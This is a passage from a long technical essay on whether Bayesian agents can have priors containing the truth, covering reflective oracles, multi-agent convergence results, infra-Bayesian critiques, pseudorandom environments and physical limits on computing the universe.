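Putnam's construction no longer defeats the mixture. The class now includes a program that queries the oracle on whether the mixture gives the next digit a probability greater than 1/2 of being 1, then writes the less likely digit. If this program has a prior weight of 2^−100, the mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most 100 bits. Each time the mixture gives one digit a probability above 1/2, the program writes the other, so the mixture loses more than one bit and the program loses nothing. On average, this can happen fewer than 100 times. After that, the mixture has to give exactly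 1/2, the oracle returns a random answer, and the sequence is a series of coin tosses to which the mixture assigns the correct probabilities.

### Known and unknown games

In 2016, Leike and colleagues concluded that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on learning to play an equilibrium applied immediately to their class. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 paper, found that this had not been formulated or proved correctly. The theorem concerns beliefs about the other players' strategies, but Leike and colleagues had not constructed the class of strategies needed to apply it. They also claimed that every player must know the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

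The new proof constructs a single strategy that each player can use to forecast every other player. The natural choice is a weighted average of all the strategies in the class, but if the weights follow the Solomonoff prior, this average has the same problem as Levin's mixture. Its forecasts divide one rising estimate by another, so they can rise or fall as the estimates improve. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that obtains its own source code and queries the oracle for the probabilities it gave to earlier moves. Because it can find these to any accuracy, it can divide by them and its estimates of the next forecast only rise. The oracle then fills in any missing probability.

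With this forecast, Bayesian players in any known, computable repeated game almost surely reach a round after which their play stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time. This randomness comes from the oracle's answers when the two moves are equally good, not from a rule requiring the players to randomize.

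If the players don't know the rules of the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which neither player knows that the game is matching pennies, or that there is another player. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds. The other always plays heads and wins one third. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but each has a prior under which departing from its own pattern almost certainly leads to zero reward forever. Such priors can give the true environment a positive probability, and both players can learn to predict what they see, but neither ever tests the belief that stops it from changing its play.

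Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, acts on it for a while, and then draws again, so sooner or later it draws one in which departing from the pattern is safe. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player does this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1 in any computable game, even if the players start out unaware of one another. Wyeth and colleagues add the condition that the prior weights must sum to 1 and be computable to any accuracy. The Solomonoff prior's weights don't meet this condition, and drawing a hypothesis from them might never finish.

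The guarantee does not protect the agent from disaster, because an agent that tests whether a disaster is real will sometimes cause a real one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that this exploration could incapacitate the agent, and that the guarantee would still hold, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

### How the class avoids the impossibility theorems

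The class meets three of Nachbar's four conditions and fails purity, because it contains a randomizing strategy that no deterministic member can imitate. Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a diagonal argument. They number all the programs that may consult the oracle. In round t, their strategy asks the oracle whether program number t is more likely than not to play heads, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Every deterministic program in the class has a number, and in the round with that number it makes a move that the strategy never makes in that round.

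A strategy like this would have been outside the class in Putnam's setting, but here it is one of the numbered programs. When its own number comes up, it queries the oracle about its own move and does the opposite, so the oracle has to answer at random.

Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can be any real number. Almost every real number has digits that no program can generate, so a player with such payoffs is generally outside the class and the convergence theorem doesn't cover her. Wyeth and colleagues point out that when a program can compute the payoffs, the oracle can produce exact ties. This is because the oracle determines how to fill in the missing probability for programs that don't finish, and those programs contribute to every forecast.

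Ties may take a long time to appear, though. Suppose Maya and Dev care only about the current round, and each has one payoff with 1,000 random binary digits. Maya's forecast after a given history doesn't depend on her payoffs, so at most one of the 2^1000 possible values of her random payoff makes her indifferent. Fewer than 4^490 histories are possible before round 490, so the chance that either player is indifferent by then is less than one in a million. Until a tie appears, neither player randomizes, and by Foster and Young's reasoning at least one is badly wrong about the other in every round.

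This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which does not bound how long convergence takes. A strategy that depends on 1,000 random binary digits will usually have a prior weight of around 2^−1000, so the opponent may incur about 1,000 bits of prediction loss while learning it.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents discussed so far forecast only what they will observe, given what they do. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a mostly Google group, each agent also forecasts its own actions. Its hypotheses are universes, which are programs that produce the entire sequence of actions and observations. Each one therefore describes the agent as well as its surroundings. The universal prior does not include the process that generates this sequence, as Wyeth and Hutter noted, so the framework needs a hypothesis class that does.

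The paper offers two solutions. One extends the reflective oracle to whole universes. The other is a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which directly answers questions about the agent's mixture, such as whether it gives a 1 more than a 60% chance of coming next after a certain history. The mixture is an average over programs that can consult the same device, so the device's answers affect the forecasts that the questions are about. The paper proves that a consistent set of answers exists, with random answers again allowed when the mixture's probability exactly equals the one in the question.

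A reflective oracle fills in the missing probability of unfinished programs arbitrarily, which adds something to the mixture that is unrelated to how simple those programs are. The inductor leaves that probability out, but it requires all agents to have the same prior and limits how many queries a program can make before each output. Its agents therefore can't plan perfectly over an infinite future, but they can plan further ahead and more accurately over time, which is enough for the paper's convergence theorem.

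Predicting one's own actions makes a difference when the world contains copies of the agent. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the other player is enough like itself to make the same move. If it cooperates, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If it defects, it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. It therefore cooperates, and would do so whenever it thought the chance of a matching move was above 5/7.

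This is evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the rest of the world. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects matter, so the agent should defect, since its move has no effect on its copy's. According to the paper, evidential reasoning suits an embedded agent because its decision is an event inside the universe it is predicting, not an intervention from outside. Defenders of causal decision theory would reply that a good forecast of one's own choice is no reason to make it. The theorems about forecasting don't settle that dispute.

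The paper also proves that a Solomonoff prior always links an agent to its surroundings to some degree. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, but if the second is a copy of the first, it takes little more than 1,000. The prior therefore gives far more weight to a particular universe with two copies than to a particular universe with two unrelated agents. The link exists for any choice of universal computer, although the choice affects how strong it is in a given case.

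An agent can make bad decisions even if its prior contains the true universe. If it treats its own actions as evidence, it may come to believe that any change in its behavior would show that it lives in a terrible universe, and so never change. The paper also proves that agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead can permanently fail to find the policy that is best by their own beliefs, even when those beliefs include the true universe. The proof uses a deliberately chosen universal computer, so it shows that this failure is possible but not that it is typical.

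### Everyone needs the same oracle

All the results about several players assume that the players consult the same reflective oracle. This matters because there are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers to the same query.

Suppose Maya and Dev now both win if their pennies match. Each player's program asks whether the other's is more likely than not to play heads, then plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. One reflective oracle could answer yes to both questions, so both play heads. Another could answer no to both, so both play tails. Each oracle is consistent, because its answers are correct when both players consult it. But if Maya consults the first and Dev consults the second, she plays heads expecting heads, he plays tails expecting tails, and both expectations are wrong.

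In this simple case, Maya would soon learn that Dev plays tails. In general, Dev's strategy may depend on his oracle in ways that no program using hers can reproduce, in which case it is outside her hypothesis class. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability distribution over sequences, however hard to compute, some reflective oracle would let a program compute it. So there is no limit to how much two players' classes can differ.

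Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. The oracle does the same job as the rule for choosing among equilibria built into the suitable sets of procedures for Binmore's problem, so the choice of oracle already determines whether Maya and Dev will meet on heads or on tails.

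A single agent that uses the oracle only to predict itself does not face this objection. An agent whose opponents are ordinary programs doesn't face it either, because the class contains every computable environment whichever oracle the agent has. But the agent itself is not an ordinary program. If nothing in the physical world can do what the oracle does, the agent can't exist there, so no one in that world can use its ability to learn about it.

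### Finding the answers

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program's guesses at its answers eventually settle on the right values. The program lists all possible questions and works in stages:

1. At stage k, it has a provisional answer to each of the first k questions. Each answer is a probability of saying yes, in multiples of 2^−k.
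2. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps each, using the provisional answers, and checks whether the results break the rules.
3. If they don't, it moves on to stage k + 1, where it adjusts the old answers slightly and adds one for the next question.
4. If no adjustment passes the check, it goes back a stage and tries different answers there.

There are finitely many possible answers at each stage, so the program goes back to any given stage only finitely often and every answer eventually settles. But nothing shows when an answer has settled. Suppose the fifth question is about the program that does the opposite of what the oracle says, and this program takes 1,000 steps to run. Until stage 1,000, the check can't detect anything wrong with the answer "always no", so anyone who stopped the search before then would have a wrong answer without knowing it. Later adjustments can move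 an answer from stage 5 by at most 1/32 in total, which is too little to bring it to the correct value of 1/2. The search therefore has to return to stage 5 and discard everything it built on the wrong answer.

The search may also take extremely long. Stage 10 already has 1,025^10, or about 10^30, possible sets of answers. When the search hits a contradiction, it goes back one stage at a time, so it may have to try a vast number of later answers before it reaches the earlier answer that caused it. Leike and colleagues prove that the search works but give no bound on how long it takes.

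Limit-computability has been suggested as a possible route to practical methods. But an agent that stops the search at a deadline is using an ordinary program in place of the oracle, and no program can compute a reflective oracle. Another program could run the substitute on a question about itself and then do the opposite of the answer. The same argument shows that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence.

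Limiting the length and running time of every program would leave only finitely many programs and questions to consider. Suppose a class contains all programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per digit and can look up the mixture's forecasts in a table. By the same kind of fixed-point argument, a consistent table exists, and a program that reads its forecast from the table can be in the class. So a bounded agent could have a realizable prior, even in a world with others like it, if it were given the table.

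Someone would still have to make the table. Covering every history of up to 100 binary digits would take about 2.5 × 10^30 entries. The entries have to be consistent with one another, because the programs behind one forecast may look up other forecasts. Finding consistent entries includes the problem of finding equilibria in finite games, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. If the agent had to do this work within its own time limit, the same proof would no longer show that it is in the class. It would have to rely on something more powerful to make the table, and other agents would have to use the same table.

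*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests that a neural network trained on records of interacting agents could play a similar role. The network makes forecasts without simulating the agents, so it avoids a regress. If a forecast is poor, the agent can reason explicitly through a few rounds of "she expects that I expect". This adds no information, but it can make up for some of the network's errors.

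The comparison is only an analogy. The reflective universal inductor is by definition consistent with the agents that use it, whereas a network learns from the behavior of past agents, and its forecasts may change what future agents do. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to train such networks to approximate Bayesian prediction reliably in a changing world. Because the network is an ordinary program, an opponent with a copy of it can also run it and do the opposite of what it predicts.

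## A stronger agent and other processes too costly to compute

An opponent that runs a copy of the agent's forecaster and then does the opposite of what it predicts needs slightly more computing power than the agent. In Kosoy's programme, such opponents are one case of irreflexivity, an agent's inability to use hypotheses that need more computing power than it has. The limit applies to any process that needs that much computing power, whether or not it is an agent.

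*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* makes the stronger claim that the agent cannot even *specify* such a hypothesis. But a rule can be easy to write down and still take too long to compute. A cryptographic hash function is a fixed procedure that scrambles a number so thoroughly that nobody knows how to predict the result without running it. Suppose a machine produces its nth digit by starting with n, applying a hash function 10^18 times in a row, and printing the last binary digit of the result. An agent could store this rule in a few lines, but if its computer applies the function ten million times a second, it needs about 3,000 years to work out one digit.

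The online post *World-models containing self-models* starts from the intuition that a bounded system should be able to arrive at any computable hypothesis the evidence supports, even one that contains a precise model of the system. The post grants that the system would need some way to reason about calculations it hasn't finished. On this view, the agent's hypotheses can include the hash rule, and the prior is formally realizable. But to apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability that the hypothesis gave to each observation, and it can't even check whether the hash rule fits the first digit.

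A commenter on MIRI's post about embedded world-models pointed out that logical induction, like the Solomonoff prior, is a theory of ideal reasoning that lies outside the class it ranks. Logical induction is an algorithm for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. It ranks strategies that run in polynomial time, but may itself take longer than that. So under such a theory, any agent that someone could build and run is one of the strategies being ranked, not the procedure that ranks them.

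### What a Bayesian agent is certain of

Kosoy's charge of dogmatism follows from irreflexivity. In the AXRP interview, she points out that a bounded agent can only work with probability distributions it has the resources to compute. A prior over many of them doesn't help, because their weighted average is itself a single distribution that the agent has to compute. So whatever its prior, the agent gives probability one to the claim that the world follows some distribution that takes little computation.

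This certainty is about the probabilities, not the events. An agent that is sure a coin is fair can make its forecasts without any calculation, yet it is also sure that no program could generate the infinite sequence of tosses, because there are only countably many programs and the fair-coin hypothesis gives each infinite sequence probability zero. So a Bayesian agent can accept that the sequence it sees is impossible to compute, but not that the right probabilities for it take more computation than the agent can do. Whether that does any harm varies from case to case.

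### A world that prints pseudorandom digits

A cryptographic generator stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long stream of digits. It is secure if no program with realistic resources can tell its output from coin tosses much better than by guessing. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but everyday encryption relies on several that nobody has broken.

Suppose a machine prints the output of such a generator, and the agent knows the generator but not its 256-bit seed. The true hypothesis, the generator with the right seed, is short and runs quickly. If a prior gave each possible seed a weight of 2^−256, the mixture would never lose more than 256 bits in total. After about 270 digits, an agent with unlimited time could almost certainly identify the seed by comparing the digits with the output of every seed. But there are about 10^77 seeds, so a computer that tested 10^18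 per second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to test them all.

The agent fails here because it doesn't have enough compute to search through all the hypotheses. Each hypothesis takes far less compute to run than the agent does, so irreflexivity doesn't quite describe this failure.

The agent can fall back on the fair-coin hypothesis and lose one bit per digit. No forecaster with similar resources can expect to do noticeably better unless it has the seed. On real coin tosses, the chance that a forecaster's total loss ends up 20 or more bits below the number of digits is at most one in 2^20, about one in a million. If a forecaster did this noticeably more often on the generator's output, running it and checking its loss would distinguish the generator from a coin. By assumption, no program with similar resources can do that.

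The agent can leave the truth out of its working prior without losing any predictive accuracy it could have had. The conclusion of the merging theorem does not hold, since an observer who knew the seed would be certain of every digit while the agent keeps assigning probability 1/2. But the agent has no way to extract the seed from the evidence in time.

Kosoy's example is a sequence in which every even-numbered digit is 0 and the odd-numbered ones can be anything, including digits that no program could produce. She objects that a Bayesian agent has to make definite forecasts about the odd digits too. This is harmless if those digits come from the generator. Suppose the hypothesis "even digits are 0, odd digits are coin tosses" has a prior weight of 1/1024. After n digits, the mixture's total loss is at most about n/2 + 10 bits. About n/2 bits of that come from the odd digits, as they would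 for any forecaster within the agent's computing budget, so the loss on the even digits stays at most about ten bits however long the sequence runs.

The argument is weaker if the odd digits have a pattern. A bad hypothesis could then gain weight by predicting ten odd digits correctly and lose it by confidently mispredicting the next even digit. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post that assesses Kosoy's programme, connects this worry to a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. They proved that a suitably rescaled Solomonoff prior learns that the even digits are zeros, whatever the odd digits are.

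### Omega and Bob

Treating the digits as coin tosses becomes dangerous when someone who can compute them also chooses which bets the agent is offered. The 2025 introduction to Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* gives an example. Omega, a very powerful predictor, has two yes-no questions, A and B. The answer to each is yes with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Omega asks Bob one of them, and Bob can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse. He gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1.00 if he is wrong.

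Omega knows the answers and can predict how Bob would respond to either question. It asks one that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Suppose Bob would say yes to both:

| True answer to A | True answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | +1.10 |
| yes | no | B | −1.00 |
| no | yes | A | −1.00 |
| no | no | either | −1.00 |

The four rows are equally likely, so Bob's average result is (1.10 − 3.00)/4, a loss of 47.5 cents per bet. Any other pair of responses has the same average loss, because both responses are right in only one of the four rows.

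Bob assumes that the question he gets doesn't depend on how he would answer it. With that assumption he will always bet, whatever else he believes about Omega, because one of the two answers must seem at least 50% likely to him, and he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on it. If he noticed that the answer to Omega's questions tended to be no, he would start saying no, and Omega would switch to questions whose answer is yes.

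Bob lacks the hypothesis "Omega asks me a question I will get wrong, if there is one." He can use it without simulating Omega, because for his purposes it means that any bet he makes will lose with probability 3/4. That takes no more computation than the fair-coin hypothesis. Omega needs a great deal of computing power to predict Bob's answer, but Bob can wait and see what he answers. The lamp that lights when the agent announces a probability of 1/2 or less was easy to describe for the same reason.

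If the game is repeated, adding the hypothesis lets Bob learn to refuse the bets. Suppose he gives it a prior probability of 1/1024 and otherwise believes the bets are fair. He will refuse once its probability exceeds about 9.5%, because the expected loss then outweighs the expected gain. Each bet adds 0.19 bits of evidence for the hypothesis on average, so he reaches that point after a little under forty bets, having lost about $18. If there is only one round, he will refuse only if his prior probability is already above about 9.5%.

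The introduction presents this as an unattractive choice. Bob must either keep losing or give up the assumption that his bet can't affect the answer, which means postulating an odd causal structure. The new hypothesis gives correct probabilities for whether he wins, which is all he needs to decide whether to bet, though it can sound as if his bet changes the truth when Omega picked the question in advance. The introduction instead proposes giving an agent a set of distributions and having it judge each bet by the distribution under which it does worst, which leads the agent to refuse from the first round.

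Bob could also profit from the game if he had a coin whose tosses Omega couldn't predict. By betting at random, he would be right half the time on either question and gain 5 cents per bet on average. So Omega's knowledge of the answers hurts him only because Omega can also predict his bets.

A cleverer Omega could ask 1,000 questions chosen at random before starting to cheat. Bob would gain about $50 from these, and the evidence against his new hypothesis would grow to more than 200 bits. After the cheating began, he would need over 1,100 more bets to change his mind, and would lose about $540 on them. He could add a hypothesis for each possible starting point ("fair until bet t, rigged afterwards"), which would cut the delay to at most about 140 bets on average. But Omega could then use a pattern that isn't on his list, and by Putnam's theorem every list that Bob can compute leaves out some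 patterns.

Bob can limit his losses without having the right hypothesis by deciding in advance to stop for good once he is down $20. Even if the game is fair, this rule gives him about a one in six chance of quitting. A Bayesian agent certain that the bets were fair would never adopt the rule, because it would expect the rule only to waste money.

The introduction also argues that if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, since he would then have a perfect model of himself. By Kleene's theorem, though, a program can contain its own full text. Bob still can't run Omega's program to the end in the time he has if that program runs his. Wolpert's theorem on mutual inference limits what the two can guarantee about each other, but Bob can see that he should stop betting without a guaranteed forecast of Omega's question.

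### Two costly functions and one easy question

The two functions on networks came from a reader's comment on the introduction. One gives the size of the largest group of points in which every two are linked, and the other the size of the largest group in which no two are. Both are NP-hard to compute, so a fast method for either would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Yet a single query on which they differ is enough to tell them apart, and the learner doesn't have to choose it. If the queries are random networks of 20 points, the learner can compute both functions by checking all of the million or so groups, and the values will soon differ.

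The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning must come from the class of hypotheses as a whole, not from the compute needed to run each one. The pseudorandom world also supports this conclusion, because every hypothesis there runs quickly but the class is too large to search.

The reply expressed doubt that anyone could specify a learnable class that includes the real universe. According to the reply, we use learning algorithms because we don't know most of what we want the agent to know, and writing in even the part we do know would take too much labor. The class therefore has to be very broad and mostly uninformative. This is a good objection to drawing general lessons from the network example, because its designer had already narrowed the possibilities to two.

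According to the reply, it is also rare, outside contrived examples, for a class that is feasible to learn to contain hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. This is more doubtful. Suppose an agent plays chess against a much stronger program. The agent can't work out the program's moves in time, or it could play just as well by making those moves itself. A natural hypothesis is that the program plays perfectly. No computer can evaluate this from the opening position, but existing tables give perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. If a rival hypothesis is that the program errs in 5% of such positions, 200 positions without an error will shift the odds towards perfect play by a factor of about 28,000. The agent still can't forecast the opening, but it has learned not to count on a mistake when few pieces are left.

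If the class is broader, the evidence can't distinguish some of its hypotheses. The program may look up its endgame moves in the same tables and play imperfectly before that, and no endgame will reveal this. Likewise, we could add a third function to the network example that agrees with the first on every network small enough to check and differs on larger ones. As the reply suggests, a broad class will contain many such hypotheses, and the agent may never find out which is true. This does little harm to its forecasts, because the hypotheses it can't tell apart agree wherever it can compute their predictions.

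Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2025), in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, make precise the complaint that an example is contrived. They study a standard kind of learning in which the learner sees labelled examples and must, on most training sets, find a rule with only a small error. Some classes of rules can be learned this way with unlimited computing power but not by any program. All the known examples of such classes depend on some numbering of proofs, formulas or programs. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor prove that, under mild assumptions, such as that a program can list the class, any natural class that is learnable at all is learnable by a program.

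Their theorem separates what a program can and can't do given unlimited time, so it doesn't settle the dispute about feasible learning. When time is limited, some natural classes could be learned only by an agent with far more computing power. One is the class of all seeds for a cryptographic generator, which must be too hard to learn for communication to be secure.

### Dependence on what the agent does

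Lacking the exact hypothesis does the least harm when the world doesn't respond to the agent's choices. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves a modest guarantee for this case. Suppose the agent knows that its actions don't affect its observations, and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability. Then an agent that maximizes expected payoff never takes an action if some other action would be better no matter what it observes. This holds however badly it forecasts, because switching to the better action would improve its payoff under every hypothesis. It can still choose badly when the best action depends on what comes next.

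The guarantee can fail if the agent merely suspects that its actions matter. In the post's example, an agent can choose between two actions, one of which requires a larger sacrifice, and neither affects what it sees. It keeps seeing a message in Morse code with a promise of a long run of rewards if it makes the larger sacrifice until a certain turn. It does so, but gets no reward. It then sees a new message with an apology and a similar promise for a later turn. Some priors give far more weight to the hypothesis that the latest message is true than to any other explanation of a message in Morse code. Each broken promise refutes one such hypothesis but not the next, so the agent can keep making the larger sacrifice for a substantial part of its life.

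The post's author thinks that this needs a contrived prior and that the Solomonoff prior would be harder to fool, since it shouldn't give much more weight to a hypothesis in which obeying the message brings the reward than to one in which disobeying does. That is plausible, but a sender who knew the agent's prior could look for the messages the agent would trust most.

The agent's hypotheses can also have the wrong form, in which case more computing power doesn't help. In counterfactual mugging, a problem Kosoy discusses, a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1 million, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain $499,950, while one that would refuse expects to gain nothing.

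In the usual setting, a hypothesis takes the agent's past actions and gives probabilities for the next observation. The agent has not acted before the toss, so each hypothesis assigns one fixed probability to receiving the million. The true probability is 1/2 for an agent that would pay and 0 for one that wouldn't. A single hypothesis can therefore be right about one of these agents but not both, and comparing the two policies requires both probabilities.

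If the game is repeated, an agent might learn a substitute such as "Omega pays after tails if I paid the last time I was asked", which depends only on past actions. With a single toss, an ordinary Bayesian agent that has just seen heads will refuse to pay. Kosoy counts this as a failure, since the same agent would have committed to paying before the toss if it could. Others would defend the refusal, because the coin has already landed and paying can only lose money.

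## A universe with short physical laws

A few lines of code can describe a machine that applies a hash function 10^18 times, even though no agent can run them in time to forecast the output. The universe may also have a short description that no agent can run fast enough to predict events. The known laws of nature fit in a few pages, and they govern the weather, other people and the agent's own circuits. If a program can carry out these laws, the Solomonoff prior gives positive weight to an exact description of the world.

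Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimated how long such a program would be. He took the standard model of particle physics, which covers every known force except gravity, added gravity, and treated the result as if it were a complete theory. He reckoned that the formulas, some twenty measured constants and the underlying mathematics would fill about three pages, and a working program about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. He guessed that the shortest program might be only a tenth as long. On these rough figures the program has between 16,000 and 160,000 bits, so the mixture's total log loss would exceed that of someone who knew the laws by at most 160,000 bits. One frame from a camera with a million black-or-white pixels is a million bits, more than six times as many.

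The program needs no separate description of the agent, its copies or a stronger rival, because all of them are arrangements of matter whose behavior the laws already cover. Similarly, the rule of the Game of Life takes a few lines whether the grid is empty or contains an enormous computer. Lewandowski and colleagues define a class of such environments, in which one fixed local rule can run an agent of any finite size. An agent can easily hold a law, even though it can't hold an exact record of the world's present state.

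An agent that someone has built also adds nothing uncomputable to the world. Unlike AIXI, it chooses its actions by running a program, so if the rest of the world is computable, the joint sequence of its actions and observations is computable too. Wyeth and Hutter observe that researchers usually assume, without proof, that a universal prior over this sequence fails for an embedded agent. But when the agent is an ordinary program in a computable world, the prior's hypothesis class contains the true process, so any failure must have another cause.

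The objection doesn't depend on the exact Solomonoff prior, which no ordinary program can use. A built agent has a computable prior, which by Putnam's theorem leaves out some computable worlds, but it need not leave out ours. A designer who knew our world's laws could write them into the agent's prior and give them a weight of 1/2.

### What the objection assumes about physics

Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* defines a computable universe as one in which time passes in discrete steps and finitely many bits describe the state at each step. Space and time are continuous in established theories, but Hutter replies that we can still encode a continuous universe as a sequence of digits, for example by numbering all the points with rational coordinates and writing a 1 for each point inside a particle. This shows that the sequence exists, but not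 that a program can generate it. If a particle's starting position is a number with endless patternless digits, no finite program can generate all of them.

The agent can treat the unknown digits as random, as it could with the unseen cells in the Game of Life. Its hypothesis then consists of the laws and a probability distribution over starting states. Quantum theory already requires probabilities. If a theory gives probability P to everything the agent has observed, Hutter adds −log₂ P bits to the theory's length, so a thousand fair quantum coin tosses add 1,000 bits. Everyone who lacks a better law must add the same number of bits, so the addition doesn't stop the prior from being realizable.

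Schmidhuber's *The New AI* assumes, following the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, that a deterministic process such as a cellular automaton computes the universe. Apparent quantum randomness would then come from a short program and add little to the length of the universe's description. Even if this is true, finding that program might be as hard for an agent inside the universe as finding the key of a good cipher.

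The actual laws must also be computable, and nobody has a complete set of them. Hutter admits that the axioms of his combined theory are probably inconsistent, and that it isn't immediately clear how to turn them into a simulation. But nobody has found a physical process that a computer with random bits couldn't simulate in principle. The assumption is reasonable, and I would grant it to see what follows.

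### The cost of running the universe

A physical system needs energy to change state, so its energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied this limit to all the matter within the distance light could have traveled since the Big Bang. He found that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. He also interpreted these numbers as the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately.

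Lloyd estimated that all the computers people had ever built had performed at most about 2 × 10^31 operations. Even if they have done a trillion times more since then, they have done less than one part in 10^76 of the universe's total of about 10^120. Better engineering can't close this gap. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), he calculated that a one-kilogram computer that put all its mass-energy into computing could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. It would need about 6 × 10^61 years to perform 10^120 operations.

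An agent only needs to simulate the parts of the universe that can affect it. Since nothing travels faster than light, an exact forecast of the next hour can leave out everything more than a light-hour away. The remaining region still includes the Sun, which has a mass of 2 × 10^30 kilograms. Because the limit on computing speed is proportional to energy, the one-kilogram computer might need 2 × 10^30 seconds to reproduce one second of the Sun.

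Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated that one observer could process at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits in the entire future, even by sending out machines at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into energy and beam it home. The limit arises because the accelerating expansion of the universe puts most matter permanently out of reach. They note that this number is comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past, so even a civilization that used everything it could reach could at best replay roughly the history that has already happened.

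These limits apply to exact simulation. Lloyd points out that most of the universe's operations are particles moving around and interacting, and few of those details affect what a camera records. The limits therefore stop an agent from forecasting with the exact law, but they don't show that the agent's forecasts must be bad.

Finding the law takes computation of its own. If each trial took one operation, 10^120 operations would be enough to try every program of up to 397 bits. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) derives a bound of 397.6 bits from similar reasoning, and suggests that the universe may have had time to discover its own basic law, because very short programs can behave as universal computers. Hutter's lowest estimate of the law's length is forty times that bound. But physicists found the laws they have by building on partial theories that they could test one at a time, not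 by trying programs blindly.

### Priors that penalize running time

A designer can make the prior itself favor hypotheses that take little computation to run. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proposed measuring a program's complexity as its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A prior based on this measure halves a program's weight whenever its running time doubles. Schmidhuber's speed prior follows a similar principle. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) justifies it by imagining a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible universe on a computer with limited resources. The programmer would use the fastest method and be less likely to run long calculations, so the probability of anything that takes n steps to compute should fall in proportion to 1/n.

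The penalty for running a program for 10^120 steps is log₂(10^120), or about 399 bits, while the program's length adds at least 16,000 bits. The penalty therefore raises the cap on the agent's total loss by at most about 2.5%.

But that calculation counts the steps of a quantum computer. The direct way to simulate n quantum bits on an ordinary computer is to keep track of 2^n numbers, which is about 2 × 10^90 numbers when n is 300. For 10^90 quantum bits, the penalty would be around 10^90 bits, and the cap on the agent's loss would be useless. The prior therefore depends heavily on which kind of computer defines it. Zuse's thesis avoids the problem by assuming that an ordinary computation produces the world efficiently. An agent confident of this would expect large quantum computers to fail, unless some fast ordinary method could reproduce their results.

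Even a mild penalty doesn't reduce the agent's workload, because the agent still has to run a hypothesis to use it. *The New AI* describes a program that runs all programs side by side and produces our universe's history as fast as the fastest program for it, apart from a constant factor that may be huge. If the fastest program is 16,000 bits long, the factor is around 2^16,000, a number with over 4,800 digits. A strict time limit would make the calculation feasible, but it would also exclude the exact law.

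### Knowing the law but not its consequences

An agent could keep the exact law in its prior and calculate only the consequences its computing power allows. It would then be uncertain about what follows from its own beliefs, which MIRI calls logical uncertainty. Hutter doesn't count this uncertainty against a theory. He notes that quantum electrodynamics is very hard to compute with but is still the theory of all electrical, magnetic and chemical processes.

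To hold a hypothesis in the stronger, Bayesian sense, an agent must be able to calculate what the hypothesis predicts. Otherwise, as with the hash rule, it can't tell how much credit the hypothesis deserves. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, an introduction to Kosoy's work, adamShimi (2021) therefore classes a learning problem as non-realizable even when the agent knows the true hypothesis, if that hypothesis is uncomputable or takes too much computation to use.

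Physicists partly avoid this difficulty by testing laws on systems simple enough to calculate, such as a hydrogen atom. An agent could do the same and become justifiably confident in the exact law, but it couldn't tell from that alone whether a storm will arrive on Thursday.

The agent could also assign probabilities to consequences it hasn't worked out, but these can be unstable. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to each of three apparently unrelated mathematical claims, A, B and C. Then it proves that A implies B. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which had a probability of 1/4, so the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Next it proves that if A is false, C must be true. This rules out half of the remaining cases in which A is false, so the probability of A returns to 1/2. If the agent keeps finding proofs of these two kinds, the probability of A may never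 settle.

MIRI traces this problem to realizability. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability distribution can respect all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so a computable prior over mathematical claims contains no correct hypothesis. MIRI allows that a carefully designed prior over a restricted set of claims might still behave well.

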